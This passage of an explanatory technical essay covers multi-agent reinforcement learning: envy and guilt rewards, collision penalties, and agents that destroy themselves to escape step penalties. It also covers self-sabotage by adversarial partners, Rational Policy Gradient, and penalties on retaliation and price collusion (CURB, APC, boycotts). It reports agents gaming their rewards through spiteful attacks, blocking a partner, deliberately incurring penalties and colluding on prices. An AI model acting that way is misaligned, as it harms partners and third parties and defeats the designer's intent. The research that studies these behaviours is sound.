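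The effect is weaker in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all of them would hunt the stag, but one prosocial agent made little difference when every agent played with every other. In another game, each of five players chose how much effort to put into a joint project whose success depended on the lowest contribution. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

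Exploration also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a grid version of the Stag Hunt in which the stag moves towards the nearest agent, and both agents must step on it at the same time to catch it. Random movement usually brings only one agent into contact with the stag, and that agent loses points and learns to stay away. Making one agent prosocial helped little, but two prosocial agents did better because each had a reason to protect the other from being gored.

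### Envy as a reason to attack

An agent that dislikes being behind can reduce its disadvantage by earning more or by making others earn less. Suppose that an attack loses the attacker c points and destroys h of the victim's. If the attacker is behind by at least h − c, the attack narrows the gap by exactly that amount. In a two-player game, an agent with envy coefficient α therefore gains from attacking when

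α·(h − c) > c, or α > c/(h − c)

In the harm game, the threshold is 1/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Hughes and colleagues searched over a range of coefficients and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. An envy coefficient of 5 is ten times the threshold, and it changes the row player's rewards to these:

| | Opponent leaves alone | Opponent harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | 4 | −9 |
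| **Harm** | 3 | 0 |

A selfish player who is attacked gets 1 point for leaving the attacker alone. An envious player in the same position also loses 10 points of reward because the attacker is 2 points ahead. It therefore prefers to attack as well, which leaves both players with 0. Mutual harm becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual peace.

The envious players are also likely to end up harming each other. Harming is the better choice for a player who expects to be harmed with probability greater than 1/(2α), which is 10% when α is 5. Learners that start by acting at random harm each other half the time. Leaving the opponent alone then earns −2.5 on average and harming earns 1.5, so both learn to harm. Selfish learners with the same random start learn to leave each other alone.

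The incentive is weaker in a group because the formula divides envy by the number of other agents. In a group of five, a coefficient of 5 becomes 1.25 per rival, which is still two and a half times the threshold if the harm game's attack targets the only agent that is ahead.

In Cleanup and Harvest, attacks are also far more destructive. A fine takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, like the Punish action in the 2026 version of these games, so the threshold is only 1/49 if the target leads by at least 49 points. But an apple is worth just 1 point, so most leads are probably much smaller, and a fine eliminates them. If nobody else is ahead, the fine immediately gives the user more reward than it takes away when the target leads by more than 0.8 points.

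In McKee and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents fined one another so often early in training that their total rewards were negative, but they soon stopped. They still over-harvested and neglected the river. Training on the original reward was therefore enough to stop the fining, but not to produce cooperation.

Hughes and colleagues' results count against the objection, because envy made agents in Harvest better off overall. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Agents that pick too many apples immediately earn more than the others, and the envious agent fines them. The fined agents learn to hold back without connecting their overpicking to a shortage much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, this benefit disappeared.

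The fines worked as a deterrent, but the envious agent imposed them because they narrowed the gap, not because they changed anyone's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient, because the fines used up much of what the group gained from the extra apples.

Envy did not help in Cleanup. Penalizing an agent for staying in the orchard may push it to try something else, but does not make cleaning the river more attractive. Guilt worked better, because an agent that has more than the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which produces apples for them. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, where agents have to limit their harvesting instead of contributing, guilt brought only a small improvement. Guilt also had to be common in the group to work, since selfish agents could exploit guilty ones.

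Envious agents can police Harvest effectively because the agents that are ahead tend to be the ones doing damage. Hughes and colleagues also tested envious agents in a game where the richer agent had done nothing wrong. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button to destroy the apples left in the other room, but gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents never did.

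## Penalties for destructive and self-destructive outcomes

Envious agents destroyed apples because their reward depended on how their payoffs compared with other agents'. A designer can instead penalise destruction directly, for instance by deducting reward whenever two robots collide. Agents can learn to avoid the penalised outcome, but one of them may always have to give way. They may also end the episode early to escape further penalties, or do damage that the penalty doesn't cover. A training method from 2025 limits agents to behaviour that makes sense under the original reward, without adding a penalty.

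### Two agents that must not collide

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid from one edge to the opposite one. In one layout the agents start face to face, and in the other their paths cross at right angles. An agent receives a reward for reaching its target edge, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid by any other edge, and a small penalty for every frame before it arrives. A collision ends the episode and penalizes both agents, whoever caused it, so the collision penalty is an outcome penalty.

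Each agent used a deep Q-network, a Q-learner whose neural network estimates the value of each action from images. The images showed the agent's own position, the other agent's position and the target edge over several recent frames, so the network could detect movement. The agents also trained on stored experience and used a second copy of the network to keep training stable.

Although the starting positions are symmetrical, the agents settled into different roles. One went straight to its target. In the face-to-face layout, the other stepped aside, and in the crossing layout it waited for the first to pass. The agent that happened to find the goal first became the one that went straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected both agents to share the effort of avoiding each other, and they explain the result with this payoff matrix:

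| | Other goes straight | Other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | r_d, r_d | r_s, r_a |
| **Avoid** | r_a, r_s | r_a, r_a |

Here r_s is the return for a straight run, r_a the return after a detour or a wait, and r_d the return after a collision, with r_s > r_a > r_d. The two outcomes in which the agents choose different actions are equilibria. This is essentially the game of Chicken, which an outcome penalty also produced in the harm game. The agents gradually settled into fixed roles, as predicted for separate learners.

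The matrix has a third equilibrium, in which each agent goes straight with probability (r_s − r_a)/(r_s − r_d). With returns of 10, 9 and −90, for example, each would go straight 1% of the time, and they would collide in one run in 10,000. Reddi and Vinnicombe give the returns only as symbols, so this rate can't be calculated for the trained agents. They also don't report how many times they repeated the training or how often each pattern appeared, so the study shows that fixed roles can emerge but not how reliably.

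The roles are also less harmful in the collision game than in the harm game, where the agent that submits earns 1 instead of 4. In the collision game, an agent that avoids earns r_a whatever the other does, so it loses nothing when the other goes straight. Fixed roles even give the highest total return in the matrix. The penalty prevented collisions but led to a small inequality. The agents had no other way to hurt each other, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have used one.

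Simpler experiments support the prediction about roles. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied the game of Chicken between agents that can predict each other's choices. When both used ordinary gradient learning, which adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its return, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving. Small differences at the start determined which agent took which role.

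More sophisticated learners can do worse. Hutter also tested opponent-aware learners, which predict how their behaviour will affect the opponent's next learning step and try to steer it. In Chicken, each tries to push the other into swerving, and sometimes both go straight, the worst outcome for both. In *COLA* (2022), a crash lost each driver 100 points, and being the only one to swerve lost 1. Learners using a different opponent-aware method appeared to settle consistently on swerving there. The severity of the penalty therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

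The amount of exploration also affects where learning can settle. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) analyses Q-learners that choose an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), so a higher temperature T makes their choices more random. In games like Chicken, learning can have three resting points at low temperatures but only one above a critical temperature.

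Applying their equations to two relative-payoff agents in the harm game, with a penalty of 10 for mutual harm, gives a critical temperature of about 2.3. At T = 1, one agent harms in about 88% of rounds and the other in about 0.1%. Just above the critical temperature, neither agent has a fixed role. Each harms in about a third of rounds, and both harm in about 12% of rounds, incurring the penalty. Heavy exploration thus makes the agents more equal but causes more of the mutual harm that the penalty was meant to prevent.

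Taking turns would avoid both problems. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) compares two ways of computing an equilibrium in a grid game where both players prefer a central path. One method always gave the path to the same player, while the other alternated between the players, which raised both the lower of the two returns and the total. But both solutions were computed in advance for a game without a collision penalty, and separate learners would have to discover the alternation themselves.

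### When agents prefer to end the episode

A penalty for each step gives an agent a reason to finish quickly, and the quickest way to finish may be to crash. Suppose that an agent is 20 steps from its goal, loses 1 point per step and receives 10 for arriving. Without discounting, its options are:

- cross the grid: −20 + 10 = −10
- collide at once: 0

The agent gets a higher return by destroying itself. A collision penalty of 5 wouldn't change this, because −5 is still better than −10. In general, if the agent has n steps left, loses c per step and receives G for arriving, the collision penalty must exceed c·n − G. Agents that have not yet discovered the reward for arriving may need an even larger penalty, because they expect only losses from continuing.

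Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They analyse AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could build. They define death as receiving no further observations or rewards and taking no further actions. In the agent's model of the environment, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance of death. If they add up to 0.9, for example, the chance of death is 0.1.

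That missing probability adds nothing to the expected return, so the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. Martin and colleagues conclude that, if all rewards are zero or higher and some action is worth more than zero, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death. They also conclude that, if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because zero is then the best return it can get.

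Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best if all policies run for the same number of steps, because every return changes by the same amount. But an agent that can end its run early can choose how many times it collects the constant. In the example above, adding 1 to the reward for each step raises the return from −10 to 10 for crossing but leaves it at 0 for an immediate collision. A designer who shifted the rewards to make training more stable could therefore turn a self-destructive agent into a self-preserving one, or the reverse.

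To fix this, the designer can make death a separate state with an explicit reward. If colliding leads to a state worth −20, the agent prefers to cross. Alternatively, the agent can keep losing 1 point per step after a collision until a fixed time limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an immediate collision would bring −100, and the agent would no longer lose fewer points by dying early. If the designer later shifts the rewards, the death state's reward must shift too. Many reinforcement learning programs value death at zero unless the designer sets another value, because they count everything after the end of an episode as zero.

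Penalties for joint outcomes carry a particular risk of encouraging agents to leave the game early, because an agent may be unable to prevent the outcome by itself. Suppose every agent in Harvest loses 1 point per step once the apples have run out. An agent that can't bring them back would do best to leave the game, if it could. The agents that raced to die first in Eldorado had a similar incentive. Attacks can create the same incentive without any penalty. A relative-payoff agent that suffers an unanswered attack in every round receives −2 each time, so it would do better to end the game for 0.

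AIXI also can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues show that each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and its estimate of the danger on its chosen course eventually falls to zero, however great the danger really is. Ordinary training avoids this by restarting agents after each failure, so they can learn from many deaths. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can't rely on being restarted, because a failure may be final.

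Martin and colleagues suggest that a preference for death might be a useful safety device. An agent with only negative rewards might shut itself down once it was capable enough, instead of becoming more capable. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, because someone would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Their proofs concern idealised agents, and they warn that real ones may behave differently. But the arithmetic of the collision example applies to any agent that maximises its return.

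### Self-sabotage in adversarial training

Agents sometimes become destructive because the designer rewards destruction. In adversarial training, an adversary tries to minimise the return of another agent, the victim, which learns to correct the weaknesses the adversary exposes. This works well in zero-sum games, where the adversary is trying to win. In a cooperative game, the adversary can succeed only by ruining its own return too.

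Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage: an added objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game. They illustrate it with a game in which both players receive the number shown:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
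| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always plays E because that guarantees the victim −1, so its behaviour is spiteful when measured by losses. The victim learns nothing useful from this, because both of its actions score −1 against E.

A related method, adversarial diversity, trains several policies to do well with their own partners and badly with one another's, in the hope that they will discover different ways to play. Lauffer and colleagues give an example with these shared payoffs:

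| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible result is one pair that plays A and C and another that plays B and E. Each pair earns 1, and players from different pairs earn a mixed score of 0. But if the player who chose C switches to D, the first pair's score falls by only 0.1, while one of the mixed scores falls to −1. With the weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues put on mixed scores in their experiments, the switch gains 0.25 from the lower mixed score and loses 0.1. The method therefore favours D, although D earns less than C whatever the other player does.

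The same thing happened in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup and serve it on plates. In a small kitchen called the cramped room, agents trained for diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner, so that nobody could serve a dish, and not from incompatible cooking routines.

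Earlier researchers had tried to prevent such sabotage by making it hard for agents to tell whether they were playing with their own partner or someone else's. The most recent of these methods, CoMeDi, still scored 2 with other partners in the cramped room, compared with 220 with its own. Lauffer and colleagues explain that hiding the partner's identity can't work in games like the one with D, where an agent loses so little by sabotage that it sabotages everyone, including its own partner.

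Lauffer and colleagues found that a penalty can also help a saboteur. In STORM, two agents collect red and green coins, and when they meet, both receive 1 if the coins they use match and 0 otherwise. The researchers deducted 0.1 from both agents' rewards for every step that either spent on one corner square. CoMeDi's agents learned to incur this deduction deliberately when they played with partners other than their own.

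As in the harm game, a penalty P on both agents' original payoffs lowers the reward of an agent that gives its partner's payoff weight w by P(1 + w), so the penalty raises that agent's reward when w is below −1. An agent that puts more weight on lowering its partner's payoff than on raising its own will therefore seek out the penalised outcome, and a larger penalty strengthens this incentive. Agents cannot exploit a deduction in this way if it applies only to the agent responsible.

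### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues solve the problem by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response, under its own original reward, to at least one policy that the other agents could play. In the first game, this rules out E, because either C or D always does better. If the victim plays A, the adversary can still play D, which is the best response to B. The victim can improve against this by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

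It is hard to impose this condition directly on a neural network, so Lauffer and colleagues developed a training method called Rational Policy Gradient. Every agent that would otherwise have a destructive objective gets a special training partner, called a manipulator. The agent itself learns only to maximise its own reward when it plays with the manipulator. The manipulator pursues the destructive objective, but it can do so only by changing what the agent learns. Each round of training works as follows:

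1. The program makes a temporary copy of each agent.
2. The copies play with their manipulators and take one or more learning steps towards higher reward.
3. The updated copies play with one another, or with the victim, and the program measures how well the destructive objective is met.
4. Each manipulator changes its behaviour in the direction that would have made step 3 more successful. To find this direction, the program calculates how the manipulator's behaviour affected the copies' learning.
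5. The real agents take one ordinary learning step against the updated manipulators.

After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the agents. An agent in the first game would never learn to play E, because E would lower its reward with any manipulator, but it would learn to play D if the manipulator played B.

An agent that trained only with its manipulator might fail with other partners because it had never trained with them. To prevent this, the agents also do a small part of their training with the partners used to measure the objective. This part had a weight of 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in Overcooked. If the weight is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

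The researchers tested the method in small matrix games, several Overcooked kitchens, STORM, and simplified versions of the cooperative card game Hanabi with three or four colours. They compared it with self-play, CoMeDi, and ordinary versions of the adversarial methods. In Overcooked's cramped room, the adversarial diversity version scored 240 both with its own partners and with others. The kitchen therefore seems to offer few truly incompatible ways to cook, and the earlier methods' low scores came from sabotage. In STORM, the new agents avoided the penalised corner with every partner.

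Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents with each method in a version of STORM where agents can't see their partners, then tested them against three kinds of adversary. An unrestricted adversary only tries to lower the victim's reward. A rational adversary has the same aim but is trained with Rational Policy Gradient. A regret-based adversary is also rational, but it looks for behaviour that the victim can't handle well and another agent could.

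| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Regret-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, rational version | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training (PAIRED) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based training, rational version | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
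| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity, rational version | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The unrestricted attack reduces every victim's score to 0 because the adversary collects no coins, so it can't be used to tell good victims from bad ones. Ordinary adversarial training fails completely for the same reason, while its rational version withstands both rational attacks. But the rational version of adversarial diversity does little better than plain self-play against the regret-based attack, and the rational attack often misses weaknesses that the regret-based one exposes.

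The method also takes a lot of computation. Training for adversarial diversity roughly doubled the running time because it doubled the number of agents, and adding manipulators slowed training by about another factor of three. The calculation in step 4 is noisy, so it requires large batches of data. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training converges to rational policies.

### Penalty or constraint

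To use a penalty, a designer must know which act or outcome to penalise, be able to detect it, and estimate how strongly the agents want to cause it. A rationality constraint requires none of this, but the designer must trust the original reward. Harming is never a best response in a single round of the harm game, so the constraint rules it out however spiteful the added objective is, whereas an act penalty must be larger for more spiteful agents.

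But the constraint also rules out kindness. For example, no rational policy cooperates in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who wants agents to make sacrifices for one another can't use this constraint, and a positive other-payoff weight would conflict with it. The constraint still allows agents to harm others when doing so increases their original reward, as robbing the other agent did in Eldorado.

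The rationality constraint also allows aggression in Chicken. Lauffer and colleagues tested a version in which each player loses 10 points in a crash. Both the ordinary adversary and the rational one always went straight, which forced the victim to give way. The constraint had no effect because going straight is the best response to a player that swerves. A rational adversary can do severe damage even in a purely cooperative game. In the cramped room, they took an agent that had learned by self-play to move clockwise around its partner, and found a rational adversary that moved counterclockwise. The two got in each other's way and scored 4.6, compared with 240 in self-play.

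The constraint is weaker still in repeated games if policies can depend on earlier rounds, which Lauffer and colleagues say their method can accommodate. Consider an opponent in the harm game that stays peaceful as long as the player attacks it in every round, but attacks forever if the player ever stops. Against this opponent, a player that always attacks earns 3 per round. A player that stops earns 4 once and at most 1 per round after that. Constant attack is then a best response whenever γ is at least 1/3. The constraint requires only that such an opponent is possible, even though no sensible opponent would behave this way. For the constraint to prevent harm, a designer would have to limit which opponents it considers, and would need to know which ones are realistic.

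Penalties can also fail by being too small to change the behaviour or so large that agents stop doing their task at all. Suppose that crossing the grid earns 10, staying put earns nothing, and an unpredictable opponent causes a collision in 1% of attempts. If the collision penalty is above 990, the agent's best choice is to stay put.

Large outcome penalties can also make agents easier to bully. In the harm game, when the penalty for mutual harm is 10, a relative-payoff agent submits if it expects to be attacked more than 20% of the time. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers this threshold to 1%, so an aggressor needs to attack only occasionally to make its victim give in.

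A penalty based on a poor proxy for harm may fail however large it is. The agents that blocked the plate dispenser didn't hit anyone or use a special harmful action, so a penalty for collisions or attacks would have missed them. A penalty for standing near the dispenser would have caught them, but also any cook fetching a plate. The constraint easily rules out blocking, because blocking earns nothing with any partner that could cook. The researchers had to watch the agents play to discover what the low scores meant. A designer who chooses a penalty without watching the agents may suppress the measured outcome while they continue to do harm.

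## Removing spite without removing deterrence

Even a designer who watches the agents closely may penalise the wrong behaviour, because some of the harm agents do to one another sustains cooperation. Selfish agents often cooperate only because they expect punishment if they don't. The punisher usually gives up some of its own reward to harm another agent, which looks like spite. A reward term that discourages this kind of harm may therefore discourage punishment too, and cooperation may disappear as a result. Each step of this argument holds only in some games.

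### How far cooperation depends on punishment

In a single round of the harm game, selfish agents leave each other alone without any threat, but threats can matter when agents share a resource. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation (2025)* simulates agents that harvest a common resource and can punish those who take too much. When the researchers disabled punishment at step 15, cooperation collapsed faster and the resource ran down sooner. But these agents followed fixed rules, so the simulation doesn't show what learning agents would do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on collective rewards and found that cooperation in their collective-action tests varied with enforcement and the situation's incentives.

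In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 1.1 and its victim −0.1. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to it. Each punished defector lost points as a fine, and the cooperator lost c points for each defector it punished.

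Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. With c = 0.4, a fine of 0.62 reduced cooperation almost to zero, while a fine of 0.63 raised it to a high level. Weak punishment was worse than none because only cooperators had to punish. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors lost an average of 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32 per round, which it could avoid by defecting.

An act penalty on harm would increase c, so these results also suggest how such a penalty might affect cooperation. With a fine of 1, cooperation fell abruptly once c passed a certain point, and it recovered only when Zhao and colleagues lowered c below that point. A designer who tries a penalty and then withdraws it may therefore not get the cooperation back. However, the agents in this study chose only whether to cooperate, and those that cooperated also had to punish.

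### When punishment is costly and when it isn't

Punishment normally harms both the punisher and the punished. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation (2023)* adds that punishers risk retaliation, so agents have an incentive to benefit from the cooperation that punishers create while leaving the punishing to others.

But an agent can also punish by ceasing to cooperate, which may not lower its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, answering defection with defection raises the punisher's payoff, so a penalty for sacrificing payoff to harm others would not apply.

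Where punishment is a separate act that lowers the punisher's own reward, a penalty can sometimes stop spite and still leave deterrence worthwhile. Suppose a partner steals 2 points from an agent every round, and the agent can stop the thefts for good by giving up 1 point to make a single harm-game attack. With γ = 0.9, the points saved in later rounds are worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 now, so a selfish agent will punish as long as the act penalty p is below 17. In a single round, a relative-payoff agent stops making unprovoked attacks once p is above 2, so a penalty of 5 would discourage those attacks but not the punishment.

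The gap between the two thresholds closes when a group shares the benefit of punishing. If the thief picks one of ten victims at random, each loses 0.2 per round on average, and stopping the thefts is worth 1.8 to each. A penalty above 0.8 then deters victims from punishing but is too small to stop the spite.

A positive other-payoff weight has a different drawback. An agent with w = 1 would never punish this thief, however long the thefts went on, because it values both players' points equally and a theft only moves points from one player to the other.

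### A penalty on retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, deliberately remove retaliation between sellers that learn to set prices. Two such sellers can end up charging well above the competitive price because each has learned to respond to the other's price cut by temporarily cutting its own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this kind of arrangement a simple penal code, in which the players follow an agreed path and switch to a punishment path as soon as one of them deviates.

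Their method, CURB, deducts an amount that depends on how much agent j's behaviour changes after agent i deviates:

rⱼ′ = rⱼ − λ·TV

TV = ½ Σ |πⱼ(a after i deviated) − πⱼ(a after i cooperated)|

The sum runs over agent j's actions a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TV is the total-variation distance, which is 0 if the agent acts the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of actions never overlap. In the harm game, an agent that harms in 5% of rounds after peace and 80% of rounds after an attack has a distance of ½(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75. It loses 0.75λ in every round, whether or not it has just retaliated, so it is penalised for holding a threat as well as for carrying it out.

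Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough λ makes such threats unsustainable. An agent that retaliates could instead respond to a deviation as if nothing had happened. This would lose it at most the full range of payoffs in each round, and it would no longer pay the penalty. A penal code also needs some minimum distance, ε, because a smaller change in behaviour would not hurt the deviator enough. Retaliation is therefore ruled out if

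λ > (highest payoff − lowest payoff)/(ε − 2α)

α is the largest share of actions that the program may misclassify as deviation or cooperation, and it must be below ε/2. If payoffs run from 0 to 4 and punishment lowers a deviator's average payoff per round by 1 point, ε is 1/4. With no classification errors, λ must then exceed 16.

The theorem covers two players with finitely many actions, bounded payoffs and a fixed agreed path, whose final policies depend only on recent history. It assumes that the program has the exact probabilities of their actions. It applies only to stable results of Q-learning that take the form of a penal code, and it doesn't prove that learning will reach one. It also doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because both sellers could learn to charge the monopoly price whatever the other did. To prevent this, CURB adds "belief injection". Every 100 rounds, the program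 gives each agent five invented experiences in which it undercuts the other seller without retaliation.

In the main experiment, two Q-learners chose among 15 prices for 3 million rounds, with 20 runs per setting. A collusion score of 0 meant competitive profits, and 1 meant monopoly profits. Untreated agents charged about 1.82 and scored 0.88. With λ = 0.2, they charged 1.47 and scored 0.003. A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect, and 0.1 had a partial effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and belief injection alone hardly reduced it. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the score near zero.

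The researchers also forced one trained seller to cut its price. Without the penalty, the other seller cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few rounds. With the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5, the other seller didn't react.

The theorem alone can't explain these results. Since ε is at most 1, λ must at least exceed the range of payoffs. By a rough calculation from the demand formula, that range is at least 1 on the experiments' scale, which is above every λ tested.

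### The same penalty in a fishery

CURB's formula does not depend on whether retaliation hurts anyone outside the game. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm receives aᵢ(12 − aᵢ − aⱼ) for an output of aᵢ. Each earns 16 if both produce the competitive output of 4, and 18 if both cut output to 3. A firm that breaks the agreement can earn 20.25 once by producing 4.5. If the other firm then returns to 4 permanently, the firm that broke the agreement earns 2 less in every later round, so the threat deters cheating whenever γ is above about 0.53.

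The same game, with the same numbers, also describes two fishing boats, where aᵢ is each boat's effort and the return per unit of effort falls as total effort rises. Holding back to 3 now conserves fish instead of sustaining a cartel. A penalty that removes the threat would push both players back to 4, which helps customers when the players are firms but leaves each boat 2 points worse off per round. Belief injection would make things worse by teaching the boats that overfishing goes unpunished.

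The same would probably happen in Harvest, where fines on agents that picked too many apples made the harvest sustainable. Agents may also protect a resource by keeping others out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used learning agents to examine how exclusion, sustainability and inequality are related. An agent that shut out only overharvesters would be responding to what they had done, so CURB would penalise it too.

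Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the designer decides what counts as a deviation and can target only the coordination that harms third parties. To do this, however, the designer must already know which retaliation is harmful.

CURB also fails to remove the simplest kind of spite. Two relative-payoff agents that harm each other in every round, regardless of what happened before, have a distance of 0 and receive no penalty. Mutual harm is their Nash equilibrium in a single round, and CURB leaves such equilibria in place by design. Using CURB against spite could therefore remove deterrence without stopping the attacks.

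### Agents built to punish

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, take the opposite approach and give every agent a way of punishing others. Their method, APC, works in three steps:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward most. The network assigns each action a probability, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
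2. The punishment is proportional to that probability, so the action that the network rates as most harmful receives the full fine.
3. The chance of punishing starts at 1. It falls with the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce the other agent's defections.

The punisher loses points too, and in the main experiments it lost as many as its target. The predictor learns from reward, but a fixed rule decides when and how severely to punish, so the agents can't leave punishing to others.

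This is important for the theoretical result. In a public goods game, n agents each decide whether to contribute e points to a pool, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally. Contributing pays once

e·r/n − e + (n − 1)·fine > 0

With five agents, e = 1 and r = 3, a contributor loses 0.4 and a defector may receive four fines, so any fine above 0.1 is enough to deter defection. The punisher's loss doesn't appear in the condition because an agent punishes whether or not it contributes. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when the punisher lost up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

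Tang and colleagues also tested APC in four grid games. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. In Snowdrift, clearing snow benefits everyone, but the agent that clears it loses some reward. Stag Hunt is a grid version of the familiar game. In Foraging, some agents can pick forbidden berries, and doing so permanently lowers the value of the others' berries. The table shows total rewards, averaged over five training runs, for the full method and two weakened versions.

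| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Chance of punishing fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Punishing the wrong actions ruined the results. Adjusting the chance of punishing made almost no difference when the agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. It did matter against an opponent programmed always to defect. APC gradually stopped punishing that opponent, while the version with a fixed chance of punishing continued. The totals leave out the reward agents lost by being punished and by punishing others, so they overstate the agents' net reward.

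Two competing methods reward agents for punishing. Under one of them, CNM, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. The bonus for punishment produced the constant mutual harm that a designer worried about spite wants to avoid.

APC avoids that bonus, but it defines defection as an action that hurts the punisher, whether or not it breaks a rule or harms the group. A seller trained this way might learn to fine a rival for cutting prices and so enforce the kind of cartel that CURB breaks up.

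### Paid fines and boycotts

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, describes an earlier method in which agents lose no reward by punishing. Each Q-learner names an action to penalise, and if its partner takes that action, the fine goes from the partner to the punisher. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, cooperation rose above 90% with penalties but stayed low and unstable without them.

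An agent that earns points from fines has little reason to care whether the target deserves them. In Schmid and colleagues' experiment with 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and punished defectors. About ten cooperated but punished other cooperators, and four on average defected and punished cooperators. Each successful fine earned the punisher 160 points, so these last two groups were not spiteful in the sense of harming others at a loss to themselves. The fines solved the problem of punishers losing points by punishing, but they also made it profitable to punish cooperators.

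Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a boycott instead of fines. A detector identifies agents that break a rule, and the others train on

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − B × (average reward of the detected defectors)

When there is one defector, this is an other-payoff weight of −B on that agent alone, so the designer deliberately gives the agents a vengeful preference. At B = 2, this preference is twice as strong as a relative-payoff agent's.

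In one test, five agents gathered apples, and a rule limited each to three at a time. Four obeyed and one took up to five.

| Boycott strength B | Apples per obedient agent | Apples for the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976 | 1,063 |
| 0.5 | 964 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 950 | 892 |
| 2 | 910 | 818 |

When all five obeyed, each collected 985, so an agent stopped gaining from breaking the rule somewhere between B = 0.5 and B = 1. The boycott also reduced the obedient agents' harvest, by about 7% at B = 2. An obedient agent would therefore do better by leaving the boycott to the others. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least 80% of agents comply.

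A boycott supports whatever rule the detector enforces, even one that leaves the agents subject to it worse off. In a game with ten agents, two of which could choose whether to comply, the boycott made obedience the equilibrium, although both earned 844 if they broke the rule and 728 if they obeyed it. Sun and colleagues defend the lower payoff as necessary to sustain the resource in the long term.

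### Separating punishment from spite

**Penalising only excess harm.** A designer could apply the act penalty only to harm beyond what deterrence requires. If an offence gains the offender g points and the victim punishes it with probability d, the punishment must take more than g/d points from the offender to deter it. For example, if a theft gains 2 points and is punished half the time, the punishment must take just over 4 points.

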